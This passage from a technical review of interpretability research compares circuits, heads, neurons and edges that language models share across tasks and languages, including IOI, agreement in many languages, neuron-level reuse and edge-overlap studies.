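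Overlap could not show that the shared heads work the same way in both tasks, so the researchers also intervened on them. On Colored Objects, the three inhibition heads are active but spread their attention over all the colours, so their signal doesn't distinguish the wrong colours from the right one. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new errors.

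The intervention supplies information about which two colours are wrong, so that rise is less impressive than it looks. The negative mover head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, and forcing that head alone to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy to 78.1%. The mover heads provide better evidence because the researchers did not intervene on them. As expected from the IOI circuit, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link from inhibition heads to mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names. But this is evidence only of what the heads can do with useful input. In the unmodified model, the inhibition heads slightly hurt performance on Colored Objects, so the model doesn't solve that task with the full IOI circuit.

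### The same tasks in larger models

The high overlap did not clearly persist in larger versions of GPT-2. Merullo and colleagues ran the first step of the search on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL and, in an appendix, listed the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the logits for each task. The two tasks' lists share five of 15 distinct heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL.

These scores are not directly comparable with 0.78, which covers every step of the circuit. A top-ten list also leaves out most of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, so a head that ranks third for one task and eleventh for the other counts as unshared. But this first step finds mover heads, which were among the clearest points of overlap in GPT-2 Medium, so the decline is probably not just a side effect of the method.

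The researchers then checked what the top IOI heads in GPT-2 XL do on Colored Objects. Four of them act as mover heads in both tasks, and a fifth acts as a negative mover head in both, although none ranks in the top ten for Colored Objects. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to reach the same answer, which makes two tasks less likely to use exactly the same heads. If so, comparing locations will tend to show less sharing as models grow, even if the tasks still use heads with the same functions.

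### Agreement in English, Spanish and Chinese

Ferrando and Costa-jussà compared English and Spanish agreement in Gemma 2B by patching its components and comparing the effects, without computing an overlap score. In both languages, the subject's number reaches the final position mainly through head 7 of layer 13. Head 4 of layer 17 also helps, and head 7 of the same layer works against the correct verb. The MLP block in layer 13 is the most influential block in both languages. The clearest difference is the MLP block in layer 17, which contributes much more in Spanish. A list of important components could count that block as shared or as specific to Spanish, depending on the cutoff.

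Their steering experiment is evidence that the main head also writes the same information in both languages. From its English outputs, they took a direction that separates singular from plural subjects. Adding this direction on Spanish sentences with singular subjects made the model prefer plural verbs, and subtracting it on sentences with plural subjects made the model prefer singular ones. The top predictions other than verbs stayed mostly the same, which suggests the intervention changed number specifically rather than disrupting the model.

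The effect was weaker in Gemma 2 2B, where the English direction greatly reduced the preference for the correct Spanish verb but completely reversed it only for plural subjects. The researchers caution that they studied one model family and two languages, and that more distant languages might not share the direction.

*The Same But Different* (2024) examines a more distant pair of languages, English and Chinese. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* as evidence that a model can use the same components for an IOI prompt and its translation. Gidi and colleagues cite it among studies that found language-specific parts or uneven transfer between languages. The two descriptions are compatible, since a model could share components for one process and use separate ones for another.

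### Agreement in 29 languages

Gidi and colleagues set out to find when languages share heads and when they don't. They tested six models from five families (BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen) on prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he". The corrupted prompt has a different pronoun. For each head $h$, they insert its clean output into the corrupted run and compute

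$$M(h)=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patch}}(h)-\Delta_{\text{corr}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corr}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the average logit of the correct verb ending minus that of the competing one. This is the same normalisation as for faithfulness, so a score of 1 means that this head alone restores the full preference for the correct ending. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator for numerical stability.) They take the absolute value of every head's score and compute the Pearson correlation between two languages, always within one model and for the same change of pronoun.

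This measure needs no cutoff, and it gives more weight to heads with large effects than rank correlation does. The researchers also tried rank correlation and found it noisier. Because it uses absolute values, this measure shows only where effects occur, so a head that promotes the correct ending in one language and suppresses it in another counts as similar.

Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which forms the prompts contrasted. The standard deviation across individual comparisons was 0.32, so the correlation for some pairs of languages was far below the average. The highest correlation we could realistically expect may also be well below 1, since each score is based on only 50 prompts per contrast and direction.

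Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not mark agreement in these contrasts. To compare them with other languages and with each other, the researchers used the metric that tracks only the logit of the target form. Similarity was much lower between these four languages and the 24 with overt agreement than among the 24. It was also fairly low among the four, which is evidence against a general set of heads that predicts verbs in every language.

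English marks agreement only in the third-person singular, as in "speaks". In all six models, English became more similar to the languages with overt agreement when the contrast required that form. This result is more informative than a comparison between different languages because the prompts stay in English. Gidi and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on whether both languages require the same grammatical operation than on which languages they are.

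Another possible explanation is that when a verb has the same form for both pronouns, changing the pronoun may barely affect the verb's logit, so the heads' scores may be small and noisy. That would lower the highest similarity these comparisons could reach, and a second sample of Chinese verbs would show by how much.

The sharing seems to develop during training, since similarity between languages tended to rise across successive checkpoints of a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model. Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, did not consistently raise or lower this similarity.

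### Arithmetic in digits and in words

Two conditions can also differ only in prompt format. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares arithmetic problems written in numerals and symbols with problems written in number words. Each problem has three terms and uses addition, subtraction and multiplication. The study extracts a circuit for each task from 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, then computes overlap and faithfulness across tasks. It also includes three purely linguistic tasks, including subject-verb agreement. These are a useful baseline, since the circuit for number words could resemble the numeral circuit because both do arithmetic, or the linguistic circuits because both process words.

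*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) links circuit sharing to behaviour, as its title indicates. Sun's work on addition, by contrast, used only numerals and predicted accuracy for groups of problems rather than individual ones. Prediction is a good test of whether two mechanisms share a location, whatever the unit of analysis. If a model is more likely to solve a problem in both formats when its circuits for the two overlap, the overlap reflects something relevant to performance.

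### One head can do several jobs

The main objection to reading shared heads as a shared mechanism is that one head can do unrelated things. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for this in all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each attention layer, using the combined outputs of its heads before the final projection. Each feature $i$ is then a direction $d_i$ that splits into one piece per head, and the share of the feature that belongs to head $k$ is

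$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For each head, the ten features with the largest shares were inspected. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

They confirmed this for one head without using the autoencoder. The features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and predicts the random-looking characters at the end of web links. They built a dataset for each behaviour and ablated every head in the layer in turn. Ablating head 2 did the most damage on both datasets. Someone comparing mechanisms by location would therefore count the head as shared between two tasks that have little to do with each other.

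The 90% figure is an estimate that depends on human judgement about which features are related, and Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed heads whose features share a more abstract pattern. A head that copies both names and colours has two jobs under a narrow description and one under a broad description. Merullo and colleagues use the broad description when they call the same heads mover heads in both of their tasks.

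The opposite error is also possible, because several heads can perform one function together. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for attention layers that contain thousands of small heads, each of which writes in only one direction. About 25% of these small heads do work that the original model spreads over several heads. One of them, in a replacement for a Pythia-160M attention layer, predicts "you" when a token that preceded "you" earlier in the text recurs, and two original heads contribute to it almost equally. If the original heads divided the same work differently in two conditions, the lists of important heads could differ.

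### Different signals into the same head

A head that appears to do the same job in two conditions may get the information it needs in different ways. Franco and colleagues developed ACC++ to trace where this information comes from. ACC++ splits the matrix a head uses to compare queries and keys into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. It treats whatever an earlier component writes along one of these directions as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on attention, removes them from the top down until the attention falls below a threshold, and keeps the removed signals as the causes of that attention. Repeating this backwards through the model gives a circuit for a single prompt.

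One study applied ACC++ to indirect object identification (IOI) with two sentence templates. In the ABBA template, the correct name comes first ("When Mary and John left the shop, John handed a key to"). In BABA, it comes second ("When John and Mary left the shop, John handed a key to"). The study described each circuit as a set of connections, together with the direction each one uses, and grouped the circuits by Jaccard distance. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group. In Pythia-160M, they formed smaller groups that followed the wording of the prompt.

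Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small is a mover head that copies the correct name under both the ABBA and BABA templates. But the signals that reach it at the final position have a negative cosine similarity between the templates, so they point in partly opposite directions. In short descriptions written by a language model, the BABA signals indicate that the correct name is the second item of a pair, while the ABBA signals refer to more general structural cues. Franco and colleagues therefore describe two upstream mechanisms that feed the same head, although they regard the descriptions as suggestive rather than conclusive. Only 63% of the signals they tested in GPT-2 Small had descriptions that fitted the relevant text significantly better than random text.

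The pattern was similar across languages. The multilingual model mGPT used many of the same components for IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. When the comparison included signals, the circuits grouped first by template and then by language, so an English ABBA circuit tends to resemble a Spanish ABBA circuit more than an English BABA circuit. Circuits also tended to differ more between more distantly related languages ($r=0.88$), but there were only six pairs of languages.

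### Whether the head's role is still the same

Arguably, different inputs do not give a head a different role. Under both templates, the mover head in layer 9 attends to the correct name and copies it, so a claim that this step is the same would hold. The evidence from ACC++ counts against the further claim that the model identifies the correct name in the same way under both templates.

Even there, the two mechanisms may be more similar than they look. Kissane and colleagues studied the signal that determines which name GPT-2 Small's mover heads avoid, and found features for whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". To test this, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts had different names and extra filler text but the same order around "and", the model kept 93% of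 its preference for the correct name, relative to a run with those outputs set to zero. When the altered prompts only replaced "and" with "alongside", it kept 43%.

The repeated name follows "and" in ABBA and precedes it in BABA, so the two templates may give one variable different values. If the model writes those values in opposite directions, this could also explain the negative similarity at the mover head, and the model would be following one procedure under both templates. The descriptions of the ABBA signals aren't simply the reverse of the BABA ones, which fits this account less well, but the descriptions are the least certain part of the evidence.

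Two heads can also seem to have the same role because the test is too easy. Heads 1 and 5 in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small are both induction heads. Kissane and colleagues altered text containing a repeated sequence so that only one token matched the earlier occurrence. Head 1's average attention to the token that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's average was still 0.43. If the test had used only longer matches, the two heads would have seemed to do the same thing.

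Gidi and colleagues offer attention patterns as evidence of a shared role. They measured how much attention heads in the top 20 of both languages gave to the pronoun, the infinitive and the rest of the prompt, and found an average similarity of about 0.93 between languages. But high similarity is easy to get with only three categories. The average profiles they report for languages with and without overt agreement have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, even though the two groups share few heads. Individual heads vary more than averages, so the 0.93 may still mean something. Testing this would require comparing it with the similarity between different heads from the same lists.

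Ablating the same heads in both conditions shows that both depend on them, which is still a claim about location. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, selected eight heads in Pythia-410M using prompts made of repeated letters, then ablated them on a task that asks which of two statements is supported by more reports. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. They did not insert the heads' outputs from the letter prompts into the language task, so they claim only that the identities of the heads transfer, not that the activations do.

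Their results on the letter prompts alone are a further reason for caution. They took sets of eight heads selected for one ordering of the letters and patched them on prompts with another. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect recovery of the effect and 0 is no better than leaving the model alone. Heads that account for an effect under one ordering can therefore fail to account for it under another.

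Exchanging signals between conditions tests a component's role more directly. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came close to this by steering Spanish verbs with a direction from English. One could take the signal entering the layer 9 mover head on a BABA prompt and insert it into the run on an ABBA prompt. If the two templates set the same variable to different values, the head should now attend to the second name, which is the wrong one. If they use separate mechanisms, the head may attend less to the correct name without reliably attending to the other.

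## Comparing individual neurons with whole components

Two tasks may use the same head or MLP block for different purposes, so comparing smaller units could reveal differences that comparing whole components would miss. Li and Subramani tested this by extracting circuits for the same tasks and models twice, once with whole components as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons.

### Measuring consistency and specificity

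The six tasks are two-digit addition, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a passage (CopyColors), and two sets of multiple-choice science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge). The five models have 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and come from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

Li and Subramani extract a separate circuit from each of 1,000 prompts per task, made of the $K$% of nodes with the highest attribution scores on that prompt. The task's consensus circuit at threshold $P$, written $S_P$, contains every node that appears in at least a fraction $P$ of these per-example circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and there are $n$ prompts, then

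$$\text{Reuse@}P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P\cap C_i|}{|C_i|}.$$

This is the average share of a per-example circuit that also belongs to the consensus circuit. If it is high, the circuits are consistent, meaning that mostly the same nodes matter on every example of the task.

To test whether the consensus circuit matters causally, the researchers ablate it by setting its activations to zero, then measure accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any part of a model may reduce accuracy, so they also ablate a random set of components from outside the circuit, of the same size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. They define necessity as the accuracy after the random ablation minus the accuracy after the circuit ablation, with the difference divided by the full model's accuracy.

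Specificity requires a comparison between tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the fall in accuracy on task $A$ when the researchers ablate the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B,$$

the damage from the task's own circuit minus the average damage from the other five. A gap of zero means that the task's own circuit is no more important to it than another task's circuit.

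Li and Subramani score the nodes with EAP-IG and, separately, with relevance patching (RelP). Like EAP-IG, RelP multiplies a node's change in activation by a gradient, but it computes the gradient as if each nonlinear step in the model were linear. The main results use $K=10\%$ and $P=50\%$.

| Unit | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
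| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent but barely specific, and the reverse is true of neuron circuits. The contrast holds when the researchers replace activations with averages instead of zeros. It weakens for larger circuits, with the neuron gap under EAP-IG falling to 18.1 points at $K=30\%$.

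Overlap between tasks follows the same pattern. Two tasks' EAP-IG component circuits overlap by 0.56 on average, while neuron circuits overlap by at most 0.19 in any model, except for those of the two ARC tasks, which overlap by 0.35 to 0.56. Still, in Gemma 2 2B, the CopyColors circuit shares an average of 200 neurons with each other task's circuit, compared with about 35 expected if neurons were selected independently. The circuits for CopyColors and the ARC tasks are also only partly task-specific in this model. These tasks lose 55% to 72% of their accuracy when their own neuron circuits are ablated, but they still lose 26% to 31% when another task's circuit is ablated.

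### What the component circuits have in common

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the consensus circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks, which is half of the model's MLP blocks, and three are attention heads. Head 10 of layer 4 puts about 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker. Head 18 of layer 15 puts 74% on the body of the prompt, often on the tokens that matter most, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. The third head splits its attention between the marker and the body of the prompt. The heads' roles look general-purpose, but Li and Subramani examined the heads on only 16 prompts per task and did not analyse the MLP blocks.

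The component ablations can show only so much because the circuits contain so many MLP blocks. For addition in this model, the average per-example circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks. Ablating the consensus circuit therefore removes the output of every MLP block, and most tasks would probably fail regardless of which heads they use. It also leaves no MLP blocks outside the circuit for a matched control. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks make up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. If each ablation removes most of the same blocks, a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising and could hide differences between the heads.

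Addition does have such a hidden difference. In another experiment, Li and Subramani kept only components that appeared in every per-example circuit, then split each pair of tasks' circuits into shared and unshared parts. Ablating addition's unshared parts removed 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the other tasks' accuracy. For the other five tasks, ablating the unshared parts hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more. The component results are therefore good evidence that the tasks depend on many of the same MLP blocks, but weaker evidence that they have no distinctive components.

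Component reuse also changes during training. Li and Subramani tracked it in OLMo-2-1B with a stricter threshold of $P=95\%$. Reuse was between 44% and 67% during the first 32 billion tokens, then fell to between 0% and 26% for most of the main training stage. The model performed near chance on most of the tasks for much of that time, so high early reuse does not mean the model had a stable way of solving them.

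### What the neuron graph leaves out

The neuron graph has roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many nodes as the component graph, but it covers less of the model because it leaves out attention heads. The omission may explain why ablating the neuron circuit for IOI leaves accuracy unchanged. Ablating only neurons can leave the heads that find and copy the right name working.

Li and Subramani's experiment with features suggests another explanation. They repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 2B using 425,984 features from sparse autoencoders, one trained on the residual stream after each layer. These features can represent what attention heads have written, but ablating the 256 features in the consensus circuit for IOI still left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, dividing its probability by at least 160,000.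 Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. A consensus circuit can therefore omit the parts that produce the answer. The neuron circuit could be omitting such parts too, in addition to the attention heads.

In most other respects, the features behaved like neurons. The specificity gap averaged 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons, and −0.2% for components. Mean reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, while component reuse was at least 91% on every task. Dictionaries four times as large did not raise feature reuse on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

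Addition was the main exception, with reuse of 41% for features and only 4% for neurons. Part of this difference comes from circuit size. The researchers selected features only from those with nonzero scores, so each prompt's circuit had about 1,100 to 3,100 features, compared with 24,000 neurons. At $K=1\%$, each neuron circuit has about 2,400 neurons and the consensus circuit for addition has 348, so reuse can be at most about 15%, still well below 41%. Different addition problems may use different neurons to write some of the same features.

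### Two attribution methods disagree about the same task

The attribution methods EAP-IG and RelP often select different components for the same task. Their two circuits for a task overlap by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG circuits for different tasks overlap by 0.56. So the method can affect which components are selected more than the task does. EAP-IG strongly favors MLP blocks, which probably contributes to both figures.

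At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlap by 0.16. Circuits for different tasks overlap by no more than 0.12 on average in any model, so changing the task alters the circuit slightly more than changing the method does. Both methods support the broad contrast between components and neurons, but they do not identify the same parts. A researcher who used EAP-IG for English and RelP for Spanish could find very different circuits even if the model handled the two languages identically.

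### Why neurons may be a usable unit

The low reuse of neurons might reflect a poor choice of unit, since many neurons are polysemantic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that researchers have underestimated neurons. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders often used the coordinates of an MLP block's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Arora and colleagues use the neurons themselves. The block's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is a reason to expect features to align with individual neurons.

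In tests on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour. This made neuron circuits about as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, without the reconstruction error that sparse autoencoders introduce. The rest of the model, including attention, was still running in these tests, so the 200 neurons aren't a complete account of agreement.

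Arora and colleagues also traced how the instruction-tuned version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The groups match those that earlier researchers found with cross-layer transcoder features in a different model, which suggests that neurons and transcoder features can support the same account of the reasoning steps. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, partly because they were easy to interpret, so the typical neuron in the circuit may be much harder to interpret.

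If a few hundred neurons can control a behaviour, a circuit of 24,000 probably includes many that barely matter. Those neurons could keep reuse low even if the important ones were stable. The figures for addition at $K=1\%$ suggest that circuit size explains only some of the low reuse.

Evidence also points to a stable core of neurons for addition. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) checked their method against 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B. Earlier researchers had found that the model uses these neurons for numerical addition and, in part, for questions about hours, months and weekdays. When Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by average attribution, the top 40 included 17 of the 28 for numerical addition and 14 of the 15 that the earlier researchers had linked to weekdays.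 Some neurons therefore recur both across addition problems and across different kinds of question that require addition.

### Different mechanisms or interchangeable neurons

Low reuse could mean that the model solves two examples in different ways, or that different neurons do the same job. Shilov and colleagues found that some neurons can replace one another. They identified the most influential neurons on ten million prompts, grouped those that repeatedly mattered together, and tested the groups on new prompts.

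One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model prefer words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers ablated all other MLP neurons in those layers except four that matter on many kinds of prompt, then tried every subset of the six. The KL divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06 with all six intact and 4.56 with none. Removing any one neuron left the divergence at 0.06 or 0.07, even though the strongest could recover most of the effect alone. Two circuits could therefore include different neurons from this group and still do the same thing.

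Some groups lack this redundancy. In a group that copies a word from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A difference in that neuron would be much better evidence of a different mechanism than a difference in a redundant neuron.

Neither result shows what causes the low reuse in Li and Subramani's circuits. A direct test would be to extract the neurons for one addition problem, then ablate all the other MLP neurons in a chosen set of layers while the model solves a second problem. If the model still gives the right answer, and removing the first problem's neurons as well makes it fail, the two problems' neurons are probably interchangeable. If the answer changes, the second problem needs something that the first problem's neurons don't provide.

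The breadth of a condition also affects how much reuse is measured. Choosing a word after "an" is a narrow behaviour, while ARC questions cover many topics and may require different knowledge. Reuse could therefore be high within each topic even if it is low across ARC questions. Shilov and colleagues also caution against assuming that every behaviour has a small, recurring group of neurons. Their groups accounted for the MLP contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The remaining prompts may not depend on small groups, or the method may have missed those groups, partly because it examines only the last token position.

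Even if reuse is low, a second extraction could still produce the same consensus circuit. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied a similar kind of stability in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. For each of 67 grammatical phenomena, they pooled examples and selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Selections from two halves of the data shared 63% to 95% of their units, a Jaccard overlap of roughly 0.46 to 0.91. Their units were coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons, so these figures may not apply to Li and Subramani's circuits. Repeating the consensus extraction on another 1,000 prompts would show how stable those circuits are.

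### Shared and language-specific neurons

Studies of multilingual models often classify individual neurons without extracting a circuit. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) calls a neuron shared if it is consistently important in every language studied, and exclusive if it is important in only one. Adding a language can shrink the shared set but never enlarge it, so the ratio of shared to exclusive neurons depends on which languages the researchers include.

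One common method, language activation probability entropy (LAPE), estimates how often each neuron has a positive activation in each language, then measures how evenly these frequencies are spread across languages. A neuron that is active mostly on Vietnamese text has low entropy and counts as specific to Vietnamese. Because LAPE measures only activity, it does not show that the model needs the neuron to process Vietnamese.

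A causal criterion is based on the effect of removing a neuron. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared the two approaches in Llama 2 7B. Their method traces each neuron's contribution to the output and selects neurons whose contributions have an unusually heavy-tailed distribution in one language. They then set the selected neurons to zero and measured accuracy on a different multiple-choice test for each language.

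| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, selected by LAPE | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, selected by CRANE | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| English, selected by CRANE | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese, selected by CRANE | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The LAPE neurons for Vietnamese had almost no effect, while the CRANE neurons reduced Vietnamese accuracy to about chance on four-option questions. But CRANE's Vietnamese neurons damaged English almost as much as its English neurons did, and its Chinese neurons damaged Vietnamese more than Chinese. A random set of the same size hurt Chinese more than CRANE's Chinese neurons did. Li and Subramani's specificity gap, applied to these figures, is 8.4 points for Vietnamese, 4.6 for English and −5.1 for Chinese. Le and Li describe the neurons as language-selective but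 not exclusive, which fits the Vietnamese result better than the Chinese one. The model's Chinese and Vietnamese scores were close to chance from the start, which left little room to measure damage.

LAPE neurons may still matter for language despite their weak effect on these tests. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found that ablating neurons selected by activation entropy worsened a model's text prediction mainly for the target language or culture, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect. Answering a multiple-choice question requires little or no writing in Vietnamese, so neurons that help produce Vietnamese words could matter for text prediction but not for the test. The location of such neurons is consistent with this explanation. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found language-selective neurons mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned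 models, and *Language Arithmetics* (2025) also found language-specific activity concentrated in deeper layers.

LAPE can also fail on text prediction. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found that, for some programming languages, ablating the neurons LAPE selected hurt the target language no more than the others. Part of the problem may be that LAPE treats a neuron with a negative activation as inactive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distribution of activations in each language. Ablating the neurons it selected did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language, while preserving performance in other languages. Activation data can therefore help find candidates, but only an intervention can show whether the model depends on them.

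Some evidence suggests that neurons become less tied to individual languages during training. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked the neurons most associated with particular concepts in BLOOM models and found a shift from language-specific to shared neurons. In one intervention on a late checkpoint, manipulating neurons identified from Spanish text led the model to write much more English than Spanish. This suggests that the neurons represented something other than Spanish itself. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that, across 57 languages, those with more similar syntax shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

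A single circuit can contain both language-specific and multilingual neurons. In the Dallas example, automatic descriptions label one neuron in the "capital" group as specific to English and another, in the next layer, as multilingual. If the question were in Spanish, the model might therefore recognise the word with a different neuron but then use the same multilingual one. Running the question in both languages and swapping the multilingual neuron's activations between the runs would test this.

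## Comparing the edges between components

When edges are the unit of analysis, two mechanisms count as the same if the same components take the same earlier outputs as input. An edge comparison can therefore distinguish two conditions in which the model depends on the same head but different later components use its output.

Edges into attention heads also show how the head uses its input, because a head has separate query, key and value inputs. Suppose an early MLP block writes "plural" at "keys" in "The keys on the cabinet". A later head that reads this through its value input can carry the number forward to "cabinet". If the head reads it through the key input instead, the number affects how much the head attends to "keys". An output read through the query input affects which key vectors get high attention.

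Separating a head's query, key and value inputs is a choice of unit. The usual count of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small includes three edges from each earlier component to each head. Merging them would leave 11,611. If a head uses an earlier component's output for its keys in one condition and for its values in the other, the two circuits share an edge in the merged graph but not in the usual one.

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

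In 2024 work on faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small. For each task, they used the smallest circuit they had found that was at least 85% faithful. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, but edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15.

Those edge scores are not as low as they look. The researchers aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the model's edges, and two random circuits of that density would overlap by 0.005 to 0.01. Differences in size also limit the score. Two variants of the Greater-Than task, one about prices and one about number sequences, had circuits of about 300 and 200 edges, so their overlap could have been at most 0.67, even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller. The Greater-Than variants had edge overlaps of about 0.4, which is much closer to that limit than to chance.

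One group of tasks shares many components but few of the edges between them. In Hypernymy, the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". In Capital-Country, it completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania". Both tasks require the model to retrieve a property of a word, and their circuits have a node overlap of 0.58, but their edge overlap does not stand out from that of unrelated tasks.

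Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks to see how well it transferred. Transfer correlated with node overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. A linear fit on node overlap explained 74% of the variation in transfer, and adding edge overlap did not improve the fit. Edges, the finer unit, were therefore no better than nodes for predicting whether one circuit could do another's task.

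Both correlations probably depend heavily on the extremes, since most pairs of tasks had low overlap and almost no transfer. In the middle of the range, overlap predicts transfer much less well. The Hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit reached only 0.2 on Hypernymy. No symmetric score can predict both results. The price and sequence variants of Greater-Than had a node overlap similar to that pair's, 0.64, but transferred well in both directions.

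The asymmetry arises partly because the Hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others and contains more of what other tasks need. The researchers tried a directional measure, the share of one circuit's parts that the other also contains. It captured the Hypernymy circuit's broad reach but overestimated the similarity of some pairs, such as Hypernymy and Greater-Than.

A more basic problem with edge overlap is that some edges matter far more than others. The edge from the input embeddings to MLP block 0 is often crucial, but plain edge attribution patching missed it for subject-verb agreement. At around 250 edges, the resulting circuit overlapped more with a reference circuit from activation patching than the EAP-IG circuit did, yet it was much less faithful. High node overlap can be just as misleading. For IOI, the smallest circuit from plain edge attribution patching that contained 90%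 of the nodes in a manually found circuit had zero faithfulness.

Weighting edges by importance would be a natural remedy, provided the weights are accurate. Hanna and colleagues encourage researchers to publish their edge scores for this purpose. But when three of the same researchers later tried weighted measures in pilot experiments, nearly all pairs of circuits looked equally similar. They attribute this to EAP-IG, which ranks edges better than it estimates the size of their effects.

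### Grammar and reasoning in larger models

Those pilot experiments were part of a larger comparison in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), which took its question from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists argue that one network in the human brain handles language and that reasoning depends on other regions. If language models had a similar division, circuits for formal tasks, which concern the form of language, would overlap with one another but not with circuits for functional tasks, such as recalling facts or keeping track of objects.

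They extracted circuits for five tasks of each kind in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks included subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of invented words. The functional tasks included IOI, Greater-Than and naming a country's capital. As before, each circuit was the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness.

Edge overlap was low for almost all pairs of tasks, with a median of 0.11. The median was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks and 0.11 for both functional pairs and mixed pairs, so the formal circuits were only slightly more alike than the others. The main exceptions were closely related tasks. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 0.43, and those for IOI, Colored Objects and a task about which box contains which object overlapped by 0.27 on average. Merullo and colleagues had found a head overlap of 0.78 between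 IOI and Colored Objects, but they used a different model and method, so the change of unit from heads to edges may explain only part of the drop.

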